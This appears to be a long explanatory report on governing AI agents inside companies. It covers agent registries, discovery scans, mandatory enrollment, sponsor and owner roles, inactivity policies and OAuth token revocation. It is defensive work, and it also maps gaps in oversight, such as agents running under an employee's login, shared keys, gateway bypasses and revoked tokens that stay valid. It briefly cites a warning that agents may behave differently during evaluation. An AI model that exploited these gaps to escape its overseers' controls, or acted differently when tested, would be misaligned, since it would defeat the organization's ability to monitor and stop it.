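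A list of agents is useful to attackers even if it contains little detail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that IDs could help attackers single out particular agents and their users, and a list of agents with wide permissions would show an intruder where to begin. Someone who could edit the list could do more damage, by approving their own agent or cutting off the company's. An organization can reduce both risks by keeping secrets out of the list, limiting who can read the permissions and recording every change. Going without a list gives little protection, because an intruder may still find the information scattered across other internal records. Cloudflare's intruder searched the company's wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and read the tickets about the response to the Okta break-in.

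### Discovery and reconciliation

An agent registry will go out of date faster than most lists. An organization corrects it by searching for all its agents, registered or not (discovery), then comparing the results with the registry and resolving the differences (reconciliation). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to do this periodically and to deny access to unregistered agents.

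*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes one way to find unregistered AI systems automatically. A scheduled program collects the activity records that AI systems send to monitoring tools and looks up the source of each record in the registry. When a source has no entry, the program creates one marked as automatically discovered and "pending review", flags it for an owner and a risk rating, and asks an administrator to register the system formally. It also saves a record of every run, including those that find nothing. Without the "pending" status, a shadow agent might appear approved merely because a scan had found it. The program can only find systems that report to a monitoring tool, so it would miss a script on somebody's laptop that doesn't.

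A scan may also fail to find an agent that is in the registry. Someone may have deleted the agent without updating the record, it may be idle, as the year-end invoice agent is in March, or the scan may have missed it. Canale and Soulis tested a detector for Windows laptops on 12 synthetic agents, and it found each of them in most of the runs. In a separate experiment, however, a single scan caught an agent that runs only intermittently about one time in three. If each scan were an independent try, five scans would catch such an agent 87% of the time and ten would catch it 98% of the time. Scans at fixed intervals are not fully independent, because an agent on a regular schedule can keep running between them. The detector also missed very short-lived agents. A single failed search is therefore not a good reason to remove an agent from the registry.

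Employee accounts also need to be checked against personnel records. The false employee at Cloudflare had a working account but presumably no personnel record, so this check might have exposed the account a week before the alert did.

*An Evidence-Based Architecture for Trustworthy Asset Discovery in Cybersecurity-Critical IT Environments* (Ogrizek Biškupić, Balković and Bencarić, 2026) objects to the common practice of entering scan results directly into the inventory as facts, because it makes the inventory look more complete than the evidence warrants. The paper proposes keeping each observation with its time and method, deciding separately which observations concern the same thing, and deriving the inventory from that. It covers servers and networks, but for an agent too, an entry that reads "last seen March 3, by network scan" shows more accurately what is known than one that reads "active".

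### Estimating what is missing

A good registry could make people overconfident about agents that are not in it, but the organization can at least estimate how many there are by comparing the registry with a scan. Suppose the registry lists 120 live agents, a scan finds 90, and 60 agents appear in both. The scan found 30 agents that nobody registered, which brings the known total to 150. Some agents will be missing from both.

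Biologists have a method for this, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second batch and see how many carry marks. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, and notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software. Applying it to AI agents is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

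estimated total = registered × found by the scan ÷ in both = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

The estimate treats the scan as a sample of all live agents. Of the 90 agents the scan found, 60, or two thirds, were registered. If the scan is as likely to find an unregistered agent as a registered one, then about two thirds of all live agents are registered. The 120 registered agents therefore imply a total of about 180, including about 30 that neither the registry nor the scan has caught. The share of scanned items that are on the list is also a standard measure for inventories of computers, and the Controls Assessment Specification's *Establish and Maintain Detailed Enterprise Asset Inventory* uses it to score accuracy. Under that specification, an inventory also fails if nobody has updated it for more than six months, which is a lenient limit for agents.

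The assumption about the scan is usually false. Agents on official company platforms are easier to enroll and to scan than scripts on laptops, so the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 180 agents on the official platforms and another 100 scripts that neither method can reach. The registry would still list 120 agents and the scan would still find 90, with 60 in both, so the formula would still give 180. The true total would be 280, and the registry would cover 43% of it. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the scan skips platforms whose agents are already enrolled, because the overlap is then too small.

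Adding scan results to the registry creates a worse problem. After the 30 new agents go in, the registry has 150 entries, including all 90 from the scan. The formula then gives 150 × 90 ÷ 90 = 150, so coverage appears to be complete. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, analyzed this error in public health, where one service often refers people to another. People who reach a second list by referral from the first provide no information about how many people are on neither. An organization that automates its reconciliation therefore has to make the estimate before it adds the new entries.

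*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used health records, reports that using at least three sources is strongly recommended, because with only two, no one can tell whether they depend on each other. For agents, a third source might be the bills from AI model providers, which would include a script that uses a pasted company key but not an agent whose model runs locally. Even three lists can leave the total very uncertain. Jones and colleagues took three lists of problem drug users in England, with 192,551 people on at least one of them. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing among the models required knowledge of how the lists were made. An administrator who knows that the registry and the scan are both more likely to include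 agents on official platforms has some of that knowledge, and can treat 180 as the minimum number of agents and two thirds as the registry's maximum coverage.

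## Making enrollment mandatory

Reconciliation finds unregistered agents only after they have started work. To stop them earlier, a company can require employees to register their agents, or it can configure its systems to block unregistered ones. The rule is easy to introduce and gives the company grounds to act against anyone who ignores it, but it doesn't stop an unregistered agent from working. If the finance system blocks unregistered agents, whoever builds the invoice agent has to enroll it before it can match any invoices.

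Six cyber security agencies recommended the stricter approach in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They advise that each agent use its own keys or certificates to authenticate every call to a service or another agent, and that a trusted registry tie its identity to approved roles. The organization should reconcile the registry with the agents that are running and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it.

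Including keys makes the rule much easier to apply. To refuse unregistered agents, a system first has to identify the caller as an agent, but it can refuse an unknown key without identifying the caller. This works only if agents don't share keys. The invoice agent uses the same supplier-database key as another automation, so registering that automation and its key would let the unregistered invoice agent in too.

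Mandatory enrollment also requires choosing an enforcement point, which is a place, such as a gateway or login service, that allows or refuses requests. The agencies want the system to check permissions on each request, because if it checks them only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.

### Creating an identity

The earliest point at which an organization can enforce enrollment is when the agent's account is created. In Microsoft's Entra, this mostly means controlling who can create blueprints, the templates for agent identities. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a setting called "Users can create agent blueprints" that lets any user in the organization create one. If the setting is off, only people with the Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role can. Microsoft's instructions require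 each blueprint to have a sponsor, so someone accountable is named even when any user can create one.

Agents can still enter an organization by other routes when the setting is off. According to Microsoft's documentation on how agent identities are created, when an employee signs in to another company's agent for the first time and accepts the consent page, Entra adds a local copy of that agent's blueprint to the organization. The agent can then create up to 250 identities there by itself. An administrator can revoke this permission only by disabling or removing the local copy. The organization controls this route through its policies on what employees may consent to. Microsoft's agent-building products also have their own settings. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, all users can access and install agents by default, but an administrator can limit this to specific users or to nobody.

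An agent can also have an identity without being enrolled. A developer who creates a blueprint through Microsoft's API has to make a second call to enter the agent in the Agent 365 registry. If that call fails, the organization has a working identity with no registry entry, so Microsoft tells developers to make both calls safe to retry. Its newer development kit does both steps automatically. A script that uses a pasted API key skips both steps because it never requests an identity.

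### Issuing credentials

A company can also refuse an agent when it requests a token. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent identity unless the organization has a policy that blocks all agents except those it has reviewed and approved. Microsoft's *Deploy Attribute-Based Conditional Access Policies for Agents* describes another method, which labels each agent with an approval status such as "HR_Approved" and labels the company's resources to match. An agent approved for personnel data then gets no token for the finance system. The method depends on accurate labels, and Microsoft notes that a miscategorized agent will lose access.

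These policies apply to the token's subject. When an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in employee, the subject is the employee, so Entra checks only the policies that apply to her, not those for agents. Some agents also have user accounts, which need a second policy because a policy for agent identities doesn't cover them. None of these policies cover keys that Entra didn't issue, such as the one for the supplier database.

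### Gateways, networks and model providers

A gateway that blocks calls to unregistered services by default, as Google Cloud's does, can stop a call regardless of the credential it carries. Even a registered agent can't use a new outside tool until someone registers the tool. Administrators can make exceptions for unregistered destinations by host and path, according to Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, so an exception can be as narrow as one address.

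According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway covers agents on only two of the company's platforms. It handles requests from agents configured to use it. Administrators can restrict agents on those platforms to approved gateways, but a program elsewhere that calls the supplier database directly bypasses the gateway. The gateway also applies weaker checks to incoming requests, because it enforces identity-based permissions only on outgoing ones. Administrators can run those permission checks in audit-only mode.

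Network controls work even if an agent has no identity and doesn't use a gateway, so they can cover scripts that the other checks miss. In May, Microsoft (2026) extended its network controls to agents on employees' devices, so that a company can limit them to approved web destinations and identify unapproved AI services. But a rule based only on destinations lets every program call an AI provider whose address the company has approved, and an agent whose model runs on the laptop doesn't call a provider.

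The model provider is the remaining place to refuse an agent. An agent can't choose its next action without a model, so losing access to the model stops its work in every system at once. A company could issue model keys only to registered agents, with a separate key for each. The provider would check the key but not the company's registry, so the company would have to cancel the key when an agent's registration ended. An employee could get around this with a personal subscription, a model on their own machine or a key borrowed from another program. Canceling the model key would also leave the agent's other credentials valid for anyone who found them.

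If nobody had enrolled the invoice agent, the company would need several different checks to stop all of its access:

| The invoice agent's access | What could refuse it |
|---|---|
| Mailbox token that an employee approved | Limits on which agents employees may consent to |
| Its own account in the finance system | Limits on who may create agent identities, or a block on tokens for unapproved agents |
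| Shared key for the supplier database | A gateway or network rule, if the agent's traffic passes through it |
| Key for the model provider | Control over who gets keys from the company's account |
| An employee's permission to approve invoices | A system that looks up the agent named in the token as well as the person, as Vault does |

If the company used only the block on tokens, then under Entra's rules the agent could no longer use its own finance account. The other four kinds of access would keep working, including the permission to approve invoices.

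### Admission gates

A company can also require an agent to pass tests before it joins the registry's approved list. In the Amazon trial described in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, six agents answered questions about personnel, payroll and leave. Each entered the registry as a draft, which other agents could not find. To be approved, an agent had to score at least 0.90 on correctness and on its use of tools, 0.80 on faithfulness and 0.70 on helpfulness. It also had to answer within 15 seconds and keep harmful answers to 5% or less. To be published, it had to keep meeting these standards over several rounds, and a person had to sign off.

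The trial tested six agents, using three models each hosted in two ways. Each agent got five prompts in the first round, and the paper marks all six as passing. The four that ran on Anthropic's Claude models were then published, while the two that ran on Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at "approved". Nova Pro had done well on single questions but scored only 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, a problem that the first test missed and the gate caught.

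The same results also show how easily a gate can fail. One of the Nova Pro agents scored 0.80 on correctness in the first round, below the required 0.90, but the paper still lists it as passing. Five prompts are also too few to support a threshold of 0.90. If each answer is either right or wrong, an agent has to get all five right to pass. An agent that is right 80% of the time would pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one that is right 90% of the time would fail about 41% of the time. More prompts would cost little, since the paper puts testing at $2.10 per agent per month, against $84 for 10,000 interactions with the most expensive model. Those figures leave out the time of the person who signs off.

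The design controls whether other agents can find an agent, but not what the agent can access. If the invoice agent were a draft but already had its finance account, it could still approve payments. Under the six agencies' advice on phased deployment, an agent starts with restricted interfaces or in an isolated environment, gains access and autonomy as evaluations support it, and loses them after failures. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a company has to keep checking them after admission.

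### Agents that use an employee's login

Most of the checks on identity and tokens work only if the agent makes requests under its own identity. Suppose an employee in accounts payable installs an agent on her laptop and starts it from her own account. The operating system treats it as a program she is running, so it can open her files and use any keys saved in them. If it works through her browser, it may already be logged in to the finance system. The agent is impersonating her, so its requests don't identify an agent that the system could look up in the registry.

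NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo warn that local agents make it hard to keep a central store of agent identities and encourage people to keep long-lived keys in local files. They are also concerned about transactions, such as payments, where an organization must be able to prove who did what. If an employee says her local agent approved an invoice without her knowledge, the finance system has no evidence either way.

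Device scanning makes some of these agents visible. In May, Microsoft began offering a way to find local agents on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers. Administrators can see which devices it runs on and block common ways of running it. By August, according to Cloud Wars, Microsoft's on-device protections also covered coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. A registry can therefore now include laptop agents. But scanning covers particular products on devices that the company manages, so it could miss a homemade script or an agent on an employee's own computer. Agents found this way also still use the employee's login.

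Fisher and Galluzzo recommend running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where they can run code and commands but reach little else. Microsoft now lets IT departments require sandboxing on Windows. A sandbox can also encourage enrollment if the employee's saved logins stay outside it. The agent then needs its own credentials to do anything useful, and the company can choose to issue those only to registered agents. If the employee logs in to the finance system from inside the sandbox, the agent is acting as her again.

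Fisher and Galluzzo also want each agent's credentials tied to the person or system that runs it. In a comment on their post, the software company Atsign described its own version, in which an agent generates a key on the machine where it runs and gets a name under that of the person it works for. The logs then show that the employee's agent acted on her authority. Fisher and Galluzzo also recommend a token that works only for a program holding a matching private key. This makes a token stolen from the laptop useless elsewhere, but it may not stop an agent that runs under the employee's account and can use her key.

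Mandatory enrollment will do little if giving an agent someone's login remains far easier than getting the agent its own credential. Fisher and Galluzzo say the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" for consumers, or they will keep sharing credentials. The same is probably true of employees.

### How much to ask of each agent

The main objection to strict enrollment is that it gives people an incentive to avoid the registry. If enrolling the invoice agent takes a ten-page form and three weeks, while running it under an employee's login takes an afternoon, a longer form would only push more people toward the login, where the registry has little effect. The surveys of shadow agents don't settle how large this shift is.

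Reviewing every agent closely may also be impractical. Spending half an hour on each of the 18,000 agents at CrowdStrike's customer would take 9,000 hours, or about five people's work for a year. Reviewers under that pressure might start approving agents without reading the forms. Fisher and Galluzzo describe people doing this when their agents ask for permission too often.

The alternative is to vary the requirements by risk. The six agencies advise classifying agents' actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and matching the safeguards to the result. A company could apply the same idea to enrollment:

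| What the agent's credentials allow | What enrollment requires |
|---|---|
| Reading ordinary files its maker can read, and writing only to the maker's own | An automatic entry with the maker as sponsor and an expiry date |
| Reading shared data or sending messages to colleagues | A named owner and sponsor, and a short check of its permissions |
| Moving money, changing access rights, deleting records or contacting outsiders | Testing, a person's approval and restricted access at first |

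If 5% of the 18,000 agents were in the last group, the same 9,000 hours would allow ten hours for each of those 900. The invoice agent would be one of them, because it approves payments. The agencies are stricter and say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would leave the last group empty.

The level of review has to depend on what the agent can access, because anyone in a hurry can describe an agent as harmless. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that a procurement agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. If each level comes with credentials that can do no more than the level allows, nobody gains anything by describing an agent falsely. An agent that enrolled automatically couldn't write to the finance system. If its maker later requested a credential that allowed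 this, the request would trigger the stricter review.

Light enrollment has a drawback too, since it can fill a registry with entries that nobody has thought about. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. Microsoft said in the same announcement that registration on that scale raises the questions of who owns each agent and what risk it carries. An expiry date helps because the maker has to renew the entry or lose the agent's access.

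Tiered enrollment is the better choice for most companies because it gives employees with harmless agents little reason to hide them and leaves reviewers time for the dangerous ones. Companies still need to stop employees from running agents under their own logins. Employees whose agents belong in the strictest group have the most to gain from doing this, so companies should put sandboxes and device scans first on the machines of people who can move money or change access.

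A company may also cut off agents it depends on if it starts refusing unenrolled ones too soon. Microsoft recommends beginning with a report-only policy, which records what it would have blocked. The company can then enroll the legitimate agents that appear in the log before it turns on blocking. But the log will miss any agent that was idle during the trial, such as one that handles only year-end invoices.

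## Owners, sponsors and orphaned agents

Enrollment ties an agent to named people, but those names can go out of date while the agent stays the same. Suppose the accounts payable manager who requested the invoice agent resigns. The company closes her login within a day, but the agent has its own finance account and keys, so it keeps matching invoices after the person responsible for it has left.

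### Owner and sponsor

An agent's owner handles its technical administration, and its sponsor is accountable for whether it should exist. Microsoft's Entra uses both roles for agent identities. According to Microsoft, an owner can change an agent's settings, manage its credentials and delete it permanently. A sponsor decides whether to renew or remove the agent, requests access on its behalf and, during a security incident, may have to say whether its behavior was expected. Sponsors can disable an agent but can't change how it logs in.

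An agent's owner and its sponsor need different knowledge. The developer who maintains the invoice agent knows which keys it holds but may not hear that finance has bought a new system. The accounts payable manager will know about the system months ahead but probably couldn't find the keys. Combining the roles also creates a conflict of interest, because a developer who spent three months building an agent is a poor judge of whether the company still needs it. If one person holds both roles, a single resignation leaves both empty. Separating the roles matters little for an agent that only sorts its maker's own files.

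Entra requires a sponsor for both agent identities and blueprints, but an owner is always optional. A person who creates an agent without naming a sponsor becomes its sponsor, unless they hold an administrator role for agents. Microsoft makes this exception so that administrators aren't responsible for agents they only set up. The person who creates a blueprint also becomes its owner, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators, so a developer who doesn't name a sponsor can end up with both roles. Microsoft expects the sponsors of published agents to come from the teams that use them. A company that wants this has to change the sponsor when it publishes the agent.

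### How an agent is orphaned

A resignation is easier to notice than the other events that can orphan an agent, because personnel records change on a known day. When a company dissolves a team, its members may all still be employed, so the registry can list an owner who has a working login but now does other work and no longer thinks of the agent as hers. The end of a project has much the same effect, and there may be no handover if people thought of the agent as part of the project.

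When a vendor closes, an agent it built usually loses its owner before its sponsor. Suppose a consultancy built the invoice agent, and one of the consultancy's developers owns it through a guest account, which Entra allows. If the consultancy closes, the company still has a sponsor who can disable the agent, but nobody who knows how it works. Routine account cleanup can also remove the owner. KBY Technologies' *Entra Guest Lifecycle Policies Are GA* describes a Microsoft feature, generally available since November 2026, that can disable or delete guest accounts after a period of inactivity, 90 days by default. A consultant whose agent never needed repairs could easily go that long without signing in, and the agent would then be left without an owner.

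*Control 1.2 — Verification & Testing Playbook*, an unofficial guide to testing agent controls at financial firms, describes an agent whose sponsor has left, whose named backup is out of date and whose quarterly confirmations have stopped. The agent still works, but nobody can tell a regulator "who approved this and who is supervising it today."

### Passing on a sponsorship

When a sponsor leaves, Entra can pass the role to the sponsor's manager. This feature is newer than the roles themselves. In December 2025, *Surfing the AI Wave* by Alex Simons, then head of Microsoft's identity business, described an earlier arrangement in which workflows notified the company that a sponsor was leaving or changing jobs, and someone could then reassign the agents. By June 2026, Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) listed automatic transfer as generally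 available.

Microsoft's documentation is less clear about how much of the sponsorship transfer happens without setup. According to the administrators' guide, Entra reassigns the sponsorship automatically. Another page lists the transfer among workflow templates, which also cover a change of role. The emails that warn managers and cosponsors do need setup, because administrators have to add them to a workflow for people who move or leave. A company should therefore test the transfer with a dummy account before relying on it.

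Even a successful transfer only updates the record. The new sponsor may never have heard of the invoice agent, and managers collect more agents with each departure. If three of a manager's staff resign and each sponsored eight agents, the manager inherits 24. The rule can also fail when a company lays off a whole team, because the manager may be leaving too, or when a guest sponsor has no manager in the company's directory. Requiring new sponsors to confirm each inherited agent within a few weeks, and suspending any they don't confirm, would show which transfers had worked.

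A company can avoid most handovers by making a group the sponsor, since the group remains when a member resigns. Entra gives every member the sponsor's rights. It accepts only Microsoft 365 groups and groups with dynamic membership, where a rule such as "everyone in accounts payable" determines who belongs. According to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026), this restriction lets Entra quickly identify who is responsible for an agent.

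A group that sponsors an agent may have forty members. If each assumes that someone else is watching the agent, it is effectively orphaned, even though any of them can disable it. A dynamic group can also become empty if a reorganization renames a department and the membership rule no longer matches anyone, while the agent's record still shows a sponsor. Groups work better as a backup to a named person. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for an agent, at most five of them groups, so a company can assign both.

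### Ninety days without use

Software can disable and delete orphaned agents that are no longer used, even if nobody reads its warnings. Entra's default policy for inactive agent identities notifies owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455 days, according to Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*. Administrators can't change these steps, but they can exempt particular agents and give a fallback address for notices about agents that have no owner or sponsor. The policy is free, but companies need a license to write their own lifecycle policies.

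An administrator has to turn the policy on. Microsoft's documentation still described it as a preview in early November 2026, according to the change tracker *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. Bradley recommends turning it on anyway, while noting that previews come without a service guarantee and that Microsoft advises against using them in production. That seems right for most companies if they first review the agents it would affect, since an identity that nobody has used for three months is a bigger risk than a preview feature that can be undone. Deletion comes a year after disabling, and deleted agent identities can be restored for another 30 days.

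Disabling inactive agents is a problem for those that run rarely, such as one that handles only year-end invoices. Suppose it last ran on December 31, 2026. Its owner and sponsor would get a notice on March 1, 2027, and Entra would disable it on March 31. When the finance department needed it again that December, it would not work until an owner or administrator turned it back on. Its identity would still exist, because deletion would not be due until the end of March 2028.

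Bradley suggests exempting such agents. An exemption keeps the year-end agent running but also removes the one automatic check on it, so if the company stops needing the agent, its access will stay open indefinitely. It may be better to let the policy disable the agent and put a reminder to re-enable it in the December closing checklist. The agent's identity is then unusable for about nine months of the year, when nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. An agent that has to act in an emergency, such as one that restores backups, should instead have the exemption and a yearly test.

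### Heartbeats

In Microsoft's *Tutorial 30 — Agent Lifecycle Management*, which teaches a toolkit for managing agents, each agent sends a heartbeat, a signal that it is still running, every five minutes. With the sample settings, the software lists an agent as a possible orphan after 24 hours without a heartbeat. An administrator can then mark it as orphaned, which restricts what it can do, and either give it a new owner or retire it.

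The tutorial's use of "orphan" is misleading, because a heartbeat gives information only about the program. If the invoice agent crashes, the software will list it as a possible orphan, although it still has an owner and only needs a restart. If the owner and sponsor have both left and the agent still runs, it will send all 288 signals every day and never appear on the list. A heartbeat is also a limited sign of health, because if the program sends it from a timer that runs separately from the agent's main work, an agent stuck on one invoice can keep sending signals.

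To find running agents that nobody is responsible for, a company has to compare the names in its registry with its current staff. Rencore, which sells governance software, shows the number of deactivated owners for each agent in its inventory. The same check would work for sponsors. The check needs names that software can match to accounts, so the plain-text owner field in Vault's registry would be hard to use. It also misses sponsors who have moved to another team, because their accounts still work.

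These methods give different results for the same agent:

| The invoice agent's situation | Heartbeat | Inactivity policy | Comparison with current staff | Asking the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It crashed yesterday and the company needs it | Flags it | No effect yet | No effect | No effect until the next review |
| It runs daily, but its owner and sponsor have left | No effect | No effect | Flags it | Nobody answers |
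| It runs only at year end | Flags it wrongly | Disables it in March | No effect | The sponsor keeps it |
| It runs daily and nobody needs its results | No effect | No effect | No effect | Finds it, if the sponsor checks |

### Asking whether the agent is still needed

The case in the last row is the hardest to deal with, because nothing about the agent looks wrong. Someone has to ask whether it is still needed, and Microsoft is only beginning to automate that check. On an event page by Perina (2026), a customer asked in May whether there was a policy that made people reconfirm their agents periodically. Lou Adesida of Microsoft answered that companies could require such reviews but had to handle them manually. Microsoft has since added lifecycle policies, also in preview, that can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with a grace period before any action.

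Entra's access packages, which bundle permissions for a limited time, already work similarly. The sponsor gets a notice before the agent's access expires and can either request an extension, which needs a new approval, or let the access lapse. If the sponsor is absent, the agent loses access, which is the right default for most agents. But this could interrupt the Monday payment report, so the people who read the report should also get the notice.

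None of this works if sponsors confirm without looking. KBY Technologies expects sponsors to be the weak point in Microsoft's policy for guest accounts, which requires them to confirm every 90 days by default. The workload would be worse for agents. At that interval, CrowdStrike's customer with 18,000 agents would need 72,000 confirmations a year. These would take 6,000 hours at five minutes each, which is hardly enough time to find out whether anyone uses an agent. If the company concentrated on the riskiest 5%, as with enrollment, spending half an hour on each of their confirmations would take 1,800 hours a year.

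Sending sponsors fewer requests would help, and so would asking them a better question. Sponsors can easily answer yes to "Is this agent still needed?", especially if they see in the log that the agent ran that morning. A company could instead ask who last used the agent's results and for what. The invoice agent's sponsor would then have to find out whether anyone still opens the table it fills, and might learn that the payment report now comes from the new finance system. A company could also add a few retired agents to the list to identify sponsors who confirm agents without reading it.

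### The test application at Microsoft

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it called Midnight Blizzard, which it linked to the Russian state, had been reading some of Microsoft's corporate email. The attackers got in through the identity of an ordinary application that had been neglected. Entra did not yet have agent identities, but a company could neglect an agent in the same way.

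By Microsoft's account, the attack began in late November 2023 with a password spray, in which attackers try a few likely passwords on many accounts. This got them into an old account that had no multifactor authentication, in a test environment. From there they took over an old test application that still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and a user account to approve them, and used the old application to grant the new ones full access to mailboxes. They read the mail of a small share of employees, including senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams, looking at first for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024. In March, it reported that the group had used information from the stolen mail to get into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems.

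An inactivity policy would have disabled the old application only if nothing was still using it, and Microsoft did not disclose whether anything was. A yearly confirmation might not have helped either, because a sponsor could truthfully have said the company still needed the application for testing. The harm came from its privileges, so someone had to ask why a test application needed them. Microsoft later advised other companies to audit the privileges of every identity, and to look hardest at those that are unknown, no longer in use or unsuited to their purpose. A confirmation form can make this routine by listing an agent's permissions next to its stated purpose.

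Once the attackers had approved applications of their own, disabling the old one would no longer have been enough to shut them out.

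## Revoking an agent's credentials and how long it takes

To stop an agent, a company has to deal with every credential the agent holds. Administrators have several ways of doing this, some of which leave the agent's existing access in place.

### Expiry, revocation, rotation, disabling and deletion

A credential expires automatically at a time its issuer set in advance, but an agent with a refresh token can get a new access token when the old one expires. Revocation makes a credential invalid before its expiry time. It applies only to particular credentials, so if the company revoked the invoice agent's mailbox tokens, the agent could still approve payments.

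Rotation replaces a credential with a new one. It is meant to lock out anyone who copied the old credential while letting the legitimate program keep working. Rotating the invoice agent's key therefore doesn't cut off the agent if someone gives it the new key. It may not cut off a thief immediately either, because the old key works until somebody cancels it.

Disabling applies to the identity that the credentials belong to. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, a disabled agent identity can't log in or receive tokens, but Entra keeps the identity and its metadata. Deleting the identity adds little protection beyond disabling it, and can leave investigators with log entries for an account they can no longer look up. In an emergency, disabling is usually better because an administrator can reverse it if the agent turns out not to be the cause of the problem.

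| Act | What it does | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Ends a credential on a date set in advance | The agent, if it can renew the credential |
| Revocation | Ends a credential early | The agent's other credentials, and sometimes the revoked token itself |
| Rotation | Replaces a credential | The agent, by design, and the old credential until someone cancels it |
| Disabling | Stops an identity from logging in and getting new tokens | Tokens it already has, and keys from other issuers |
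| Deletion | Removes the identity | The same tokens and keys as after disabling |

Microsoft also describes how a company can temporarily block all of its agents during an incident. This takes three policies, which block agents' own identities, the user accounts that some agents have, and people signing in to agents. Microsoft recommends running the policies in report-only mode first, so a company should prepare them before an incident. The block may miss some agents built in earlier versions of Copilot Studio, because these can have ordinary application identities. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents under application identities instead, where they are harder to recognize.

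### Why a canceled token can still work

Whether revocation takes effect at once depends on how the service that receives a token checks it. Some access tokens are random strings with no meaning of their own. When the invoice agent presents one, the finance system has to look it up with the issuer, so it detects a canceled token on the agent's next call.

Other tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes down who the token is for, what it permits and when it expires, then signs this text with a private key. For each call, the finance system checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the token has not expired. It does not have to contact the issuer, so the check is fast and works even if the issuer is down.

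The same independence makes the token hard to cancel. Suppose the issuer gives the invoice agent a 60-minute token at 1:40 and an administrator revokes it at 2:00. The issuer records the revocation in its own database, but the agent's copy of the token doesn't change. If the agent calls the finance system at 2:10, the system accepts the call because it checks only the signature, which is still correct, and the expiry time, which is 2:40.

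The issuer could stop using its signing key and tell every service to reject signatures made with it. That would invalidate the token and every other token signed with that key, including those of agents that have done nothing wrong.

### Short lifetimes

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly. If a token lasts five minutes, the agent has to keep going back to the issuer for a new one, and the issuer can refuse. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for canceling OAuth tokens, suggests this for systems that don't check with the issuer on every call.

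Short lifetimes help only if the issuer refuses to renew the credential, so the company has to revoke the refresh token as well. The lifetime should also suit the agent. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo observe that people commonly deploy short-lived agents, but that not all of these people realize the credentials should be equally short-lived.

Shorter token lifetimes add traffic and make agents more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token loses access during the outage. With 60-minute tokens whose renewal times are spread evenly, only about one agent in six would need a new token in that time.

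### Asking the issuer

A service can also check each token with the issuer, even if the token is self-contained. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the standard way to do this. The finance system sends the agent's token to the issuer, along with proof of its own identity. The issuer checks whether the token has expired, whether it has been revoked and whether it is valid for the finance system. It replies that the token is active or inactive, and the finance system allows or refuses the call.

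Asking the issuer about every call can be slow, so Richer allows services to store an answer for a while. If the finance system stores "active" for one minute, a token that the issuer revokes a second later will work for another 59 seconds. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems store no answers. A service must never keep an answer past the token's expiry time.

The service also has to decide what to do when it can't reach the issuer. If it refuses all calls, an outage at the issuer stops every agent. If it accepts tokens anyway, an attacker who can disrupt the connection can keep using a revoked token. For approving payments, refusing is safer.

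### The revocation request

The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues defines how a program can ask an issuer to cancel a token the program holds. The program sends the token and its own login details to a dedicated address at the issuer. The issuer confirms that it gave the token to that program, then invalidates the token. The standard calls for immediate invalidation, but allows that some of the issuer's servers may learn of it later than others.

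This request is poorly suited to emergencies because the program that holds the token has to send it. Programs typically do so when a person logs out or uninstalls an app. A rogue agent has no reason to send the request, and an administrator would need the agent's token and login details to send it on the agent's behalf. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that the standard is not, in general, a defense against token theft. An administrator normally cuts off a rogue agent through the issuer's own controls, which the standard leaves to each issuer. The request is more useful in an orderly retirement, when a well-behaved agent can ask for its tokens to be revoked as it shuts down.

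An orderly retirement can also leave an agent with access, because issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but supporting the same for access tokens is only recommended. If an issuer can't revoke access tokens, they keep working after the agent has returned its refresh token. Revoking only the access token is worse, because the refresh token may stay valid and the agent can then use it to get a new access token within seconds.

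The issuer reports success both when it has revoked a token and when the submitted token was invalid to begin with. A shutdown script that sends a garbled copy of the token will therefore record a success while the real one still works. A careful script would try the old token afterward and check that the service refuses it.

### Refusing tokens issued before a set time

An agent that runs as a thousand copies at once may have a thousand tokens, and listing them all would be slow. A company can instead set a cutoff time for the agent and refuse any of its tokens issued earlier. This works because tokens can carry their time of issue. Richer's standard also lets the issuer include that time in its reply.

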